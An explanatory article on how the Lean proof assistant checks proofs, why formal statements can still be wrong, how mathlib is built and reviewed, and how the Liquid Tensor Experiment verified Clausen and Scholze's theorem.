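# Machine-checked proof as a foundation for building on earlier results

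## What a proof assistant checks and what it leaves to people

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks proofs down to the basic rules of logic. People write the definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Examples include HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq (now Rocq) and Lean, which is the most popular among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the Lean manual dates the first release to June 2014.

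Such programs are in demand because new theorems depend on older ones, and an error in an early result can invalidate everything that relies on it. Nobody rereads all the earlier proofs. According to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, mathematicians instead rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. This mostly works, but it is a judgement about authors and editors, and it is harder to rely on when a proof is very long or when many proofs arrive at once. A sign error has already led to the retraction of three of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on number theorist Kevin Buzzard's blog.

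Once a machine has checked a proof, a later author who cites the theorem needs to understand what it claims but can skip reading the proof. How far this holds depends on exactly what the machine checked.

### How Lean checks a proof

In programming, a type specifies what kind of thing a value is. For example, 7 has the type "natural number". Lean treats mathematical statements as types too, so "6 is even" is a type whose values are its proofs. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that a number with a given property exists is a pair consisting of a particular number and a proof that it has the property. Lean checks a proof by checking that it has the right type, which is the same kind of check a compiler makes to ensure that a program never multiplies a number by a word.

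Hardly anyone writes these objects by hand. Users mostly write tactics, short commands such as "rewrite using this equation" or "argue by induction on n", and Lean runs them to assemble the full object, the proof term. The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects every proof, then works out the term's type and compares it with the statement the user set out to prove. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide to the kernel, a proof's correctness depends on this one comparison. The two types must match after the kernel unfolds definitions and carries out calculations, so it can confirm that 2 + 3 = 5 by computing.

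With this division of labor, nobody has to trust the tactics. A tactic may be long, badly written or the guess of a language model, but if it produces a faulty proof term, the types don't match and the proof fails. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a supposed proof that 3 is odd, which sets k = 2 in the equation 3 = 2k + 1. Lean rejects it because 2 · 2 + 1 is 5.

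### A lemma and a theorem that uses it

Lean's *Quantifiers and Equality*, a chapter of the online textbook for Lean, defines even numbers and proves that the sum of two of them is even. With the variables renamed, the short version of the proof looks like this:

```lean
def IsEven (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ b, a = 2 * b

theorem even_plus_even {a b : Nat} (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) :=
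  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨m, hm⟩, ⟨n, hn⟩ => ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a number a as even if there is some b with a = 2b. The theorem takes two hypotheses, `ha` and `hb`, which are proofs that a and b are even. Its statement runs up to the second `:=`, and its proof follows. The `match` line gets a number m with a = 2m from `ha`, and a number n with b = 2n from `hb`. To show that a + b is even, the proof has to supply half of it, which is m + n. The tactic `rw` does the remaining algebra by rewriting both a + b and 2(m + n) as 2m + 2n.

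A second theorem can now use the first:

```lean
theorem three_evens {a b c : Nat}
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) (hc : IsEven c) :
    IsEven (a + b + c) :=
  even_plus_even (even_plus_even ha hb) hc
```

The inner use of `even_plus_even` proves that a + b is even. The outer use combines this with `hc` to prove the statement, that a + b + c is even. The numbers m and n appear nowhere. As the course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explain, a proof term refers to earlier lemmas by name rather than copying in their proofs. The textbook also has a longer proof of `even_plus_even` that spells out each step, and anyone could swap it in without changing `three_evens`. The lemma is therefore a checkpoint, a result checked well enough for later work to use without redoing it.

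Suppose, though, that the author of the lemma never finished it. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`:

```lean
theorem even_plus_even {a b : Nat} (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := sorry
```

Lean accepts this with a warning at the lemma, and `three_evens` still compiles. According to the Lean reference manual, the editor displays blue double check marks beside a proved theorem even when a lemma it depends on contains a `sorry`. People can legitimately use the placeholder to work on the later parts of a project before the earlier parts exist. But Lean accepts it in place of a proof of any statement, true or false. Someone could put a `sorry` under the claim that every number is even, and then correctly derive from that claim the theorem that 3 is even.

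One command exposes the gap:

```lean
#print axioms three_evens
-- 'three_evens' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. `sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. The command lists every axiom that `three_evens` depends on, directly or through other theorems. A reader who sees `sorryAx` in the list knows that the theorem is unproved, without having to find the lemma that uses `sorry`. When someone restores the real proof, `sorryAx` disappears from the list.

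Some axioms belong in the list. Finished work in mathlib, the large shared library of mathematics in Lean, rests on three standard ones, which Lean's *Axioms and Computation*, another chapter of the textbook, explains:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` concerns the common step of treating different things as the same, for instance all numbers that leave the same remainder on division by 7. It makes related elements equal after that step.
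- `Classical.choice` produces an element of a collection from the bare fact that the collection is not empty, with no recipe for finding it.

Together they give Lean the ordinary logic of working mathematicians, including the rule that every proposition is either true or false. Any further name in the list needs an explanation. Users can declare new axioms, and Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the reference manual, demonstrates the risk by assuming a falsehood and deriving 2 = 5 from it. Other entries show that a proof relied on Lean's compiler for a heavy calculation, and so depends on a much larger piece of software than the kernel. The same chapter shows how a project can fix the expected list in its own code, so that an update to someone else's library triggers an error if it adds a new axiom.

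### The statement is a separate matter

None of this tells a reader whether the theorem is the one that the author had in mind. Buzzard's example on Xena is a short Lean definition with the name `FermatsLastTheorem`, whose content is:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The formula means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. This is false, even though it compiles and looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's claim is about positive whole numbers, so requiring a and b to be positive would fix the formula.

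The definition compiles because it only names a statement, and the statement doesn't have to be true. The kernel would reject any attempted proof of this one, so the mistake would soon be found. Misstatements that can still be proved are more worrying. If the definition of `IsEven` above used ≤ instead of =, a would count as even whenever a ≤ 2b for some b, which holds for every number. The line stating `even_plus_even` would be unchanged, the theorem would still have a proof (a slightly different one), and the axiom report would be clean, but the result would be worthless. A reader could catch the error only by checking the definition.

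A reader can understand a one-line definition in seconds. But Buzzard notes that for a theorem at the edge of research, a reader may have to get through many thousands of lines of definitions to understand the statement. For some of OpenAI's 722 papers, the Lean code states only an intermediate result, not the main claim.

### What a reader still trusts

After a successful check with a clean axiom report, a reader who relies on the theorem is still trusting several things.

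- The logic has to be consistent, so that nobody can derive a contradiction from its rules. Lean uses a form of type theory, whereas most mathematicians learn set theory. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper in which B. Werner translated standard set theory into a type theory of this family, and a dialect of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinities. A contradiction in that dialect would therefore also be a contradiction in the enlarged set theory.
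- The kernel has to implement the logic correctly, on hardware that runs it faithfully. Kernels can have bugs, as a 2026 postmortem of one in Lean documents. Separately written checkers can recheck the same proof, and a false theorem would then have to get past all of them.
- The axioms have to be acceptable. The three standard ones are uncontroversial in ordinary mathematics.
- The definitions have to mean what their names suggest, and so do the definitions that they use in turn.
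- A person has to have read the formal statement and judged correctly that it expresses the informal claim.

The parts that people must check take very different amounts of work. All work in Lean shares the same logic, kernel and standard axioms, so an expert's time spent on the kernel benefits every theorem. Definitions from a well-read library also benefit from earlier review, though less. A new statement has had no such review, so somebody has to read it.

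Lean translates the readable notation that users type into the kernel's sparser language. The kernel checks whatever comes out, so a mistranslated proof does no harm, but a mistranslated statement could mislead. One user in Lean's Zulip Chat Archive considers it extremely unlikely that an accidental mistranslation would both pass the type checker and remain provable in the expected way. However, an author can deliberately redefine familiar notation so that a statement doesn't mean what it appears to mean. The Lean manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones and recommends stricter checks for both, starting from a copy of the statement written by a trusted person.

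### Formalization before mathlib

Three large projects showed that formal checking could handle serious mathematics. In December 2008 Georges Gonthier published an account of a formal proof, in Coq, of the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* reports that Gonthier and a team next formalized the proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, which says that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable. A group is an algebraic system with a single reversible operation, and a solvable group can be built up in stages from groups in which the order of combining elements does not matter. The proof printed in 1963 is 255 pages long, according to slides from the Topos Institute (2023). The formal version took six years, according to *A Machine-Checked Proof of the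 Odd Order Theorem*, and relies only on the axioms and rules built into Coq.

The third project grew out of a failure of peer review. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. The version later formalized consists of a 300-page text and three computer programs. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that twelve referees worked on the 1998 proof for years, then gave up from exhaustion. The full proof appeared in 2006 without complete certification from the referees. By then Hales had launched a project to check the proof by machine.

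That project finished in 2014 after about 20 work-years and produced roughly 500,000 lines of formal proof. Most of the proof is in HOL Light, whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long. A laptop can check the main argument in about five hours. The hardest of the three computer calculations, a set of nearly a thousand inequalities, took about 5,000 processor-hours in the cloud. A second group later repeated it and got identical results.

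Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they corrected hundreds of small errors, and one significant error in the most technically demanding part of the original text. They also found a bug in one of the original programs. It had not affected the 1998 proof, but it caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two cases. The team verified the theorem by a related route, but they decline to say that they verified the 1998 proof, because they reworked the argument heavily to make it easier to formalize.

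They took care over the statement as well. The usual phrasing speaks of density, which would have brought a theory of volume into the formal statement and given readers more definitions to check. Hales and colleagues instead count the centers of the balls. Each ball has radius 1, so any two centers are at least 2 apart. The formal statement says that for every such arrangement there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $r \ge 1$, a sphere of radius $r$ around the origin contains at most

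$$\frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2$$

centers. A ball of radius 1 takes up $1/r^3$ of the volume of a sphere of radius $r$. Dividing the bound by $r^3$ therefore gives the fraction of the sphere that the balls can fill, namely $\pi/\sqrt{18} + c/r$. The second term accounts for effects at the edge and shrinks to nothing as the sphere grows, which leaves $\pi/\sqrt{18}$, or about 0.74. A patient reader can confirm all this with school geometry.

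Hales calls a hand translation between two proof assistants the weakest link in the whole project. One of the three calculations lists every configuration that could violate the conjecture, and the team proved in Isabelle that the list is complete. No tool could readily transfer that proof to HOL Light, so someone translated the statement by hand, and the HOL Light part of the project assumes it. Unlike a `sorry`, this assumption has a machine-checked proof, but only a human reader confirms that the two versions of the statement mean the same thing.

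Formal proofs worked as checkpoints for the collaborators on the Kepler conjecture. Groups in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh divided up the lemmas, and a formal proof of any lemma moved the project forward no matter who had written it. Outsiders got less from the project because Hales's team mostly proved each lemma in the narrowest form that the conjecture required. For example, they avoided matrices altogether and formalized only a special case of the Jordan curve theorem, a basic fact about closed loops in the plane. The Feit–Thompson team, by contrast, had built general libraries of algebra for others to use. Hales writes that his project would benefit from further work to organize it and open it to other uses.

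## Mathlib: one library that later proofs can cite

Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, in 2017 from parts of Lean's core library. By October 2026, according to Hales, it held nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. The definition count is somewhat inflated because Lean generates many definitions automatically. In 2022, *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Brasca) reported 99,058 theorems and 275 contributors.

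Mathlib's results were meant from the start for other people to use. An author who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on the inner product of two vectors, can cite mathlib's version by name instead of proving it. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives this library of existing results as the main reason to use Lean.

### How a library differs from a pile of proofs

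Suppose two teams each formalize a theorem about polynomials, and each writes its own definition of a polynomial. Both theorems may be correct, but nobody can combine them until someone proves that the two definitions agree. The Kepler project had a similar problem when it moved a statement from one proof assistant to another. To avoid such problems, Mathlib keeps everything in one library and aims for one definition per concept. *Growing mathlib* explains that the library isn't split by subject because any part of mathematics could be useful in combination with any other.

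The definitions are also broader than a textbook's. A calculus textbook can assume that all its numbers are real, but Mathlib's calculus also works over the p-adic numbers, a family of number systems from number theory, and its manifolds (curved spaces) can have infinitely many dimensions. Lean Community's *Mathlib's values* asks contributors to write theorems that assume as little as possible and conclude as much as possible, whereas the Kepler project's lemmas were narrow. When an author drops an assumption, later users don't have to prove it before applying the theorem.

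Finally, the whole library compiles together at one version with no `sorry`, and the maintainers promise to keep accepted code working indefinitely.

A correct proof without these properties can be nearly useless to anyone else. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions that a team of mathematicians was already formalizing. The team tried to clean up the AI's code, then found it easier to discard it and do the work properly, still with a lot of help from AI. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who are prominent Lean and mathlib contributors, conclude from this in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that a formal proof isn't worth much if nobody uses it. That seems right for theorems like this one, which nobody doubted, but a formal proof of a theorem in doubt is worth having even if no one builds on it.

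### SampCert: a privacy tool built on mathlib

Some of mathlib's users are not mathematicians. Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset by adding controlled random noise to the data. The program that draws the noise, called a sampler, has to follow the right probability distribution. A faulty sampler can leak personal information or distort the results.

A team under Jean-Baptiste Tristan at Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed SampCert, an open-source Lean library of privacy algorithms with machine-checked proofs. According to Lean's website, AWS has deployed algorithms verified this way in Clean Rooms, its service for analyzing several companies' data together. The new implementation is twice as fast as the old one. In *Verified Collaboration*, De Moura (2025) attributes the speedup to the proofs, because Tristan could try aggressive optimizations knowing that Lean would catch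 any bug they introduced.

SampCert's proofs use Fourier analysis, number theory and topology from mathlib, and de Moura writes that the project would not exist without the library. He is Lean's chief architect and was working at AWS, so he is not a neutral judge. But a privacy team seems unlikely to have formalized three branches of mathematics from scratch to check a sampler.

### From pull request to merged theorem

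A contribution begins as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that other people can inspect before it enters the library. One of Brasca's examples, pull request 13585, is about the field obtained by adding to the rational numbers a number ζ whose pᵏ-th power is 1 (and no smaller positive power is), for a prime p. Its lemma shows that the "integers" of this field are exactly the numbers that can be built from ζ and the ordinary integers by adding and multiplying. The author added 275 lines and received around ten comments and suggestions, and the work was merged in two weeks.

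A similar pull request today would go through these steps, according to Lean Community's *How to contribute to mathlib*:

1. Automatic checks compile the library with the change included. They also run linters, programs that look for poor style and common mistakes, and check that nobody has slipped in an extra axiom.
2. If the checks pass, the pull request joins a public review queue. Anyone may comment. When a reviewer asks for changes, the pull request leaves the queue until the author has dealt with them.
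3. A member of the reviewer team, a group of experienced contributors, recommends it for merging. This step is optional.
4. A maintainer gives the final approval.
5. A bot called bors builds the library with the change once more, and merges it if everything compiles.

The third step reduces the maintainers' workload. *Scaling mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025) reports that reviewers had recommended 1,659 of 4,986 merged pull requests before a maintainer approved them.

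Since the kernel has already checked the proofs, human reviewers can focus on whether a definition means what a mathematician would expect, whether the theorem is general enough, whether it belongs in that file, and whether the proof will survive future changes. The first question matters most to someone who cites the theorem later, because a compiler can't check it. Later use also tests the definition. If mathlib had adopted the faulty version of `IsEven` described earlier, someone would soon have tried and failed to prove that 3 is not even.

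### Changing a definition that other files use

Sometimes a definition turns out to be awkward after thousands of results depend on it. Brasca describes a case involving additive monoids, which are collections with a zero and a well-behaved addition, such as the whole numbers, vectors or polynomials. In every additive monoid, one can multiply an element m by a whole number through repeated addition, so 3 · m means m + m + m.

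Polynomials have a second multiplication, which multiplies each coefficient: 3 · (1 + X) = 3 + 3X. For polynomials with whole-number coefficients, the two multiplications always give the same answer. But Lean couldn't see this by unfolding the definitions, as it can with 2 + 3 = 5. It needed a proof. A user could therefore get stuck on the goal

$$3 \cdot (1 + X) = 3 \cdot (1 + X)$$

where the two sides look identical but the dots stand for different operations.

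Sébastien Gouëzel solved the problem by changing the definition of an additive monoid. Each one now comes with its own multiplication by whole numbers, together with a proof of two laws:

$$0 \cdot x = 0, \qquad (n+1) \cdot x = x + n \cdot x.$$

The laws require the result to agree with repeated addition, but they don't specify how to compute it. For polynomials, mathlib can now supply the coefficient-by-coefficient definition, so that both dots stand for the same operation. If an author supplies no definition, Lean uses repeated addition.

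Gouëzel's change added 1,010 lines, removed 671 and touched 117 files. Contributors discussed it at length beforehand, and some proofs became slower and needed fixing. Lean recompiles every file that depends on a changed definition and reports an error wherever a proof no longer works, so nobody had to work out from memory which results were at risk. Because bors merges only a version in which everything compiles, the author has to make all the repairs in the same pull request. By contrast, if the author of a standard textbook changes a definition, no one can list the later papers that the change breaks.

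Recompiling finds proofs that fail, but it doesn't detect when a change to one of a theorem's terms alters the theorem's meaning and the proof still compiles. In Gouëzel's case the two laws ruled this out. In general, reviewers have to catch such changes. Because of this risk, mathlib doesn't let contributors label a pull request "easy", which would speed up its review, if it changes any existing definition or theorem statement.

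### Keeping old code working

Bors protects only mathlib itself. Many large projects live in their own repositories and use a fixed version of mathlib, so their maintainers have to make repairs whenever they update it. If a project falls too far behind, contributing its results back to mathlib may become impossible. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the community tries to limit these problems.

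Most of the breakage comes from simple renaming. When contributors rename a theorem, they keep the old name for several months and mark it as deprecated. Code that uses the old name still compiles, but with a warning that gives the new name. Similarly, when they rename a file, they leave the old one in place to direct users to the new one.

Linters are meant to prevent breakage. In 2025 mathlib had 26 that check code as people write it, plus ten from the packages it depends on, and 17 that check finished definitions and theorems. One of them detects fragile proofs. The tactic `simp` simplifies a goal using every suitable lemma in the library, and `rw` rewrites one specific expression. If `rw` comes straight after `simp`, the proof may break when somebody adds a new simplification lemma, because `simp` may then change the expression that `rw` was meant to rewrite. Another linter flags assumptions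 that a proof never uses, which sometimes reveals that a theorem is more general than its author thought. A prototype warns about subtraction of natural numbers, because Lean evaluates 2 − 3 to 0. This helps with statement fidelity, since an author who forgets the rule can easily state the wrong theorem.

Compile time needs constant attention too, because everyone shares one growing library. A server measures the library's speed after every change to the main version, and a bot reports any measurement that moves by 5 percent or more. Lean spends much of the compile time working out what ordinary notation means. To interpret a + b, it has to find the right addition for that type of object by searching a web of general facts, such as that every ring has an addition. The web used to include a separate entry for each combination of algebraic structure and ordering, such as ordered monoids, ordered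 groups and linearly ordered groups. Yuyang Zhao replaced these with separate entries for the algebra, the ordering and the compatibility between them. That cut the time Lean spends on such searches by 20 percent and sped up compilation of the whole library by 6 percent. Anne Baanen made a similar change to the part of the library that handles functions, which reduced the number of processor instructions in a full build by 19 percent.

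Baanen and colleagues also hoped for a new module system in Lean, which would loosen the rule that Lean must fully check a file before compiling anything that depends on it. Mathlib adopted the system in about March 2026. Ullrich (2026), who carried out the conversion, wrote in September that mathlib would soon start warning dependent projects that hadn't adopted it, which would free mathlib's contributors to attempt more ambitious reorganizations.

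The mathlib community keeps count of problems it has put off fixing. Between 2021 and 2023 it moved the library from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which is in effect a different language. At the peak, volunteers converted about a million lines in ten months. Where they couldn't translate something faithfully, they used a workaround and left a "porting note" describing the problem. The finished library contained well over 5,000 of these notes, each marking a piece of technical debt, meaning work that functions now but creates extra work later because it is hard to read, reuse or change. By 2025 about 1,500 were left. A script posts the current totals to the community's chat every week, and each pull request displays its own effect on them. Baanen and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to fix the debt that someone is counting, so the community also keeps an open list of problems that are harder to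 measure, such as unwritten rules that everybody follows.

### The shortage of reviewers

All of this depends on a small number of people, many of them volunteers with teaching jobs. The library and the number of proposed changes have grown much faster than the group that can approve them:

| | September 2022 | September–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 99,058 | about 230,000 |
| Contributors | 275 | 650 |
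| Open pull requests | more than 500 | just under 2,000 |
| Maintainers | 25 | 26 |

The number of maintainers rose to around 30 at one point in 2025. The reviewer team, which includes the maintainers, had 53 members in October 2025. Most open pull requests are not waiting for a reviewer; some need changes from their authors or depend on other pull requests. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap*, a plan for helping the library scale, puts the backlog at about 300, with a median wait of around two weeks, but still identifies review as the main constraint on mathlib's growth. The Initiative plans to hire a professional editorial team of research mathematicians and aims to answer 90 percent of review rounds in under a week by September 2026.

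*MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether AI could help speed up review, using versions of past pull requests that had already compiled. The systems had to distinguish versions that mathlib accepted from those that were later revised or never accepted. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, correctly approved 92 percent of the accepted versions but recognized only 12 percent of the others. Its average over the two groups was 52 percent, while a program that approved everything would score 50. The test is a little harsh, since a reviewer may have asked for a trivial revision, or an author may have abandoned a sound pull request for reasons that don't appear in the code. Models newer than those tested, which date from early 2026, may well do better.

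So far AI has mostly added to the reviewers' work. In September 2025, Rothgang suggested in the Lean community's chat that contributors should have to disclose their use of AI, because people and AI systems make different kinds of mistakes and a reviewer needs to know which kind to look for (*policy proposal*, 2025). One participant objected that reviewers should judge the quality of a contribution, not ask who helped with it. Another worried that people would hide their AI use if reviewers held it against a pull request.

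Mathlib's rules allow contributors to use AI, but they must say which tools they used and how, and they must understand and be able to vouch for every line they submit. According to the guidance as of March 2026, AI-written code falls far short of mathlib's standards, and a pull request from someone unwilling to learn to write Lean by hand takes maintainers more effort than it is worth.

AI has since become much better at proving theorems, and Avigad and colleagues want a high-quality library far larger than today's. Mathlib can't absorb that much material at its present rate of review. Its contribution guide already recommends separate repositories for projects meant to move quickly or outside the maintainers' expertise. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have gone further with a proposal called "merely true". The blogger thequantummilkman discusses it in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*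 as a way to send AI-generated contributions to a separate library.

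## The Liquid Tensor Experiment: checking a proof its author was unsure of

Hardly anyone doubted the theorems in mathlib before volunteers formalized them. On December 5, 2020, Peter Scholze, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, asked for a machine check of a theorem he had doubts about. He and Dustin Clausen had already written a proof in lecture notes, and Scholze thought the theorem might be his most important to date. The project took the name Liquid Tensor Experiment, after the rock band Liquid Tension Experiment.

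### What the theorem says

Clausen and Scholze want to replace topological spaces, the usual setting for studying nearness and continuity, with new objects called condensed sets, because topology and algebra combine badly. For example, the real numbers can be given their usual notion of nearness, or none, so that every number stands alone. Sending each number to itself is a continuous map from the second version to the first, and it matches the numbers one to one. The two versions are still different, but the standard algebraic tools can't detect the difference unless both are treated as condensed sets.

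Condensed sets are built from profinite sets, which are limits of finite sets. One example is the set of all infinite decimal expansions starting with "0.", where each later digit has ten possible values. Gluing together pairs such as 0.0999… and 0.1000… turns this set into the interval from 0 to 1.

The theorem is about how two groups can combine into a larger one. Consider the group with two elements, 0 and 1, in which 1 + 1 = 0. Two copies of it can make a group of four elements in two ways. One is to take pairs and add each half separately. The other is a clock with four hours, where the hours 0 and 2 form one copy and the distinction between odd and even hours gives the other. An object called Ext¹ keeps track of these possibilities, so in this case it has two elements. If the first, trivial way is the only one, Ext¹ is zero. Ext², Ext³ and so on do the same for longer chains of pieces.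 Clausen and Scholze's theorem is that

$$\operatorname{Ext}^i(\mathcal M_{p'}(S),\, V) = 0 \quad \text{for all } i \ge 1,$$

where 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1. Here S is a profinite set and $\mathcal M_{p'}(S)$ is a space of measures, which are ways of spreading positive and negative weight over S. V is a p-Banach space, a space of vectors in which multiplying a vector by a number a multiplies its size by |a|ᵖ. In the condensed world, then, these two kinds of object combine only in the trivial way.

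If that is right, mathematicians can treat much of real functional analysis, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces of functions, as algebra. They would cite the theorem without reading its proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed. Scholze gave this as one reason for wanting a machine check, and wrote that being 99.9 percent sure was not enough.

### Why ordinary review left doubt

According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, Scholze worked out the proof in one week in July 2019, almost entirely in his head. By Thursday only one piece was missing, and he went to a bar with friends. He finished the proof on Friday despite a hangover, because he feared he couldn't rebuild the argument after a weekend away from it. He wrote it down that November.

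Study groups around the world were reading about condensed mathematics, but as far as Scholze knew, all of them had stopped short of this proof. It is hard to check in pieces because it involves a hierarchy of constants that have to be chosen in exactly the right order, and its central induction proves a statement with six alternating phrases, "for every … there is … for every …" and so on. Scholze also had reason to distrust other people's approval, because he had once written a proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory, and it convinced some top mathematicians but turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

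Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Freiburg, was willing to lead the formalization but worried that after two years of work everyone would say they already knew the theorem because Scholze had proved it. He asked Scholze to say publicly that the check was important, and Scholze responded with the challenge of December 2020.

### How a blueprint works

The team organized the work with a blueprint, a readable proof plan that software turns into a map of what is done and what isn't. Patrick Massot developed the software in 2020 for an earlier project. Its documentation, *Lean blueprints*, describes the main ingredients, which fit together like this:

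1. The authors write the proof in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics, in far more detail than a journal article. They split it into definitions and lemmas small enough to formalize one at a time.
2. Each entry gets a label. A `\uses` command lists the other entries it relies on, separately for the statement and for the proof.
3. Someone writes the statement in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and a `\lean` command records its name. On the blueprint's web page, the entry then links to the code.
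4. The command `\leanok` marks a statement as formalized, and later does the same for its proof.
5. The software draws a graph with one node per entry and arrows for the dependencies, and colors each node by its state.

Suppose a team wants to prove that the sum of four odd numbers is even. One entry of its blueprint might be:

```latex
\begin{lemma}
  \label{lem:odd_plus_odd}
  \lean{odd_plus_odd}
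  \leanok
  \uses{def:even, def:odd}
  The sum of two odd numbers is even.
\end{lemma}
\begin{proof}
  Write them as $2m+1$ and $2n+1$. The sum is $2(m+n+1)$.
\end{proof}
```

The statement has a `\leanok` and the proof doesn't, so this lemma still needs a formal proof. The whole graph has five nodes, shown here with the software's default colors:

| Node | Relies on | State in Lean | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
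| Definition of "even" | nothing | written | light green |
| Definition of "odd" | nothing | written | light green |
| Lemma A: even + even is even | "even" | proved | dark green |
| Lemma B: odd + odd is even | "even", "odd" | stated, ready to prove | green border, blue inside |
| Theorem: the sum of four odd numbers is even | both definitions, lemmas A and B | proved, assuming B | green |

A newcomer can take on lemma B knowing only what "even" and "odd" mean. Someone else has already proved the theorem by using B on each pair of numbers and then A on the two results. The theorem is green but not dark green because it still depends on a `sorry`, like `three_evens` in the earlier example. Once somebody proves B and marks it, both nodes turn dark green.

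The colors are reliable only if people keep the marks accurate. Massot's software can check that every Lean name in the blueprint exists, but `\leanok` and `\uses` are claims by the author. In *LeanArchitect*, Zhu, Monticone and colleagues (2026) present a tool that works out the dependencies and state of each proof from the Lean code. When they converted five large projects, they found missing arrows in one blueprint and an unused theorem in another.

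An accurate dependency graph can also expose a wrong statement. In a project on the prime number theorem, Terence Tao noticed that an AI-generated proof of one lemma didn't depend on any of the lemmas around it. This was suspicious because a hard result would normally need those preparatory lemmas, and the lemma's statement turned out to be wrong. Lean didn't flag an error because the proof was valid for the statement as written.

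Zhu and colleagues also tried the method with AI systems as the contributors. GPT-5 Pro wrote a blueprint for a version of Taylor's theorem in several variables, and the prover Aristotle filled in the proofs. After some revision, only three nodes were still unproved, which narrowed the search for the problem to those nodes. The problem was that the statements used the wrong notion of derivative at the ends of an interval, which made some of the lemmas false. A person corrected the statements and finished the proofs by hand.

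### From Theorem 9.4 to the full theorem

Scholze told the team that the part he was unsure of was Theorem 9.4 of the lecture notes, a very technical statement from which the main theorem follows. According to the project's guide, Lean community's *lean liquid*, the team therefore split the work into proving Theorem 9.4 and then proving that it implies the main theorem. The blueprint has one dependency graph for each part.

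Commelin took a month to write the statement of Theorem 9.4 in Lean, and then opened the project to others. He posted pieces of the proof on the Lean community's chat, and people volunteered for the ones that suited them. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student at Cambridge, spent a week on Gordan's lemma, which was close to his own work in combinatorial geometry. Scholze answered questions throughout. In the slides for a talk, *Breaking the one-mind-barrier* (Commelin, 2022), Commelin says that about 15 people contributed and that they didn't need to understand the big picture. Commelin himself had failed every time he tried to follow the proof on paper, and he came to understand it by formalizing it.

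Lean accepted Theorem 9.4 at 1:10 a.m. on May 29, 2021, less than six months after the challenge.

The second half took more than another year. Much of the algebra in the main theorem didn't exist in Lean yet, including the general theory behind Ext. But people could work on results that depended on the missing parts, as Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, show with this line:

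```lean
instance : abelian (Condensed Ab) := sorry
```

The line asserts that condensed abelian groups (those in which the order of addition doesn't matter) form an abelian category, a setting where the standard tools of algebra work. As soon as the line was in place, everyone could use those tools. Others then broke the assertion into smaller ones, each with its own `sorry`, and proved them one by one. Commelin and Topaz describe each `sorry` as a debt that Lean keeps track of. When a proof is postponed in an ordinary paper, the reader has to check that the argument isn't circular, whereas Lean rules out circular arguments.

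The team treated Ext similarly, listing the properties it should have and using a placeholder for its definition. They later needed a more general Ext that applied to whole chains of groups. Proofs that used only the listed properties still worked after the change, and Lean flagged those that relied on details of the old definition. Commelin admits that some of the larger revisions were still painful.

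The team finished on July 14, 2022, during a workshop in the United States. In *blogpost*, a chat thread about the announcement, Commelin (2022) credits 18 people with the formalization, including himself and Adam Topaz, who contributed much of the algebra. The code came to about 91,000 lines, with some 3,500 lemmas and theorems and 2,360 definitions, not counting what it used from mathlib.

### What formalization found in the proof

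The proof was correct, apart from what Scholze called the usual slight imprecisions, two of which worried him. Commelin quotes his account in the slides of a later talk, *Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2023).

The first problem involved quotient norms, which mathematicians use when they treat a family of vectors as a single point. The point's size is the greatest lower bound of the vectors' sizes, which no vector in the family has to attain. A subtlety with these norms had Scholze "sweating a little bit" for a day, until a minor change to the argument fixed it. The second concerned the third hypothesis of Lemma 9.6, along with some imprecision around Proposition 8.17, and was also easy to correct. But Scholze said the proof "walks a fine line" and might have failed if some step had needed constants quite different from the ones he had claimed. He had hoped a machine check would catch slips of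 this kind.

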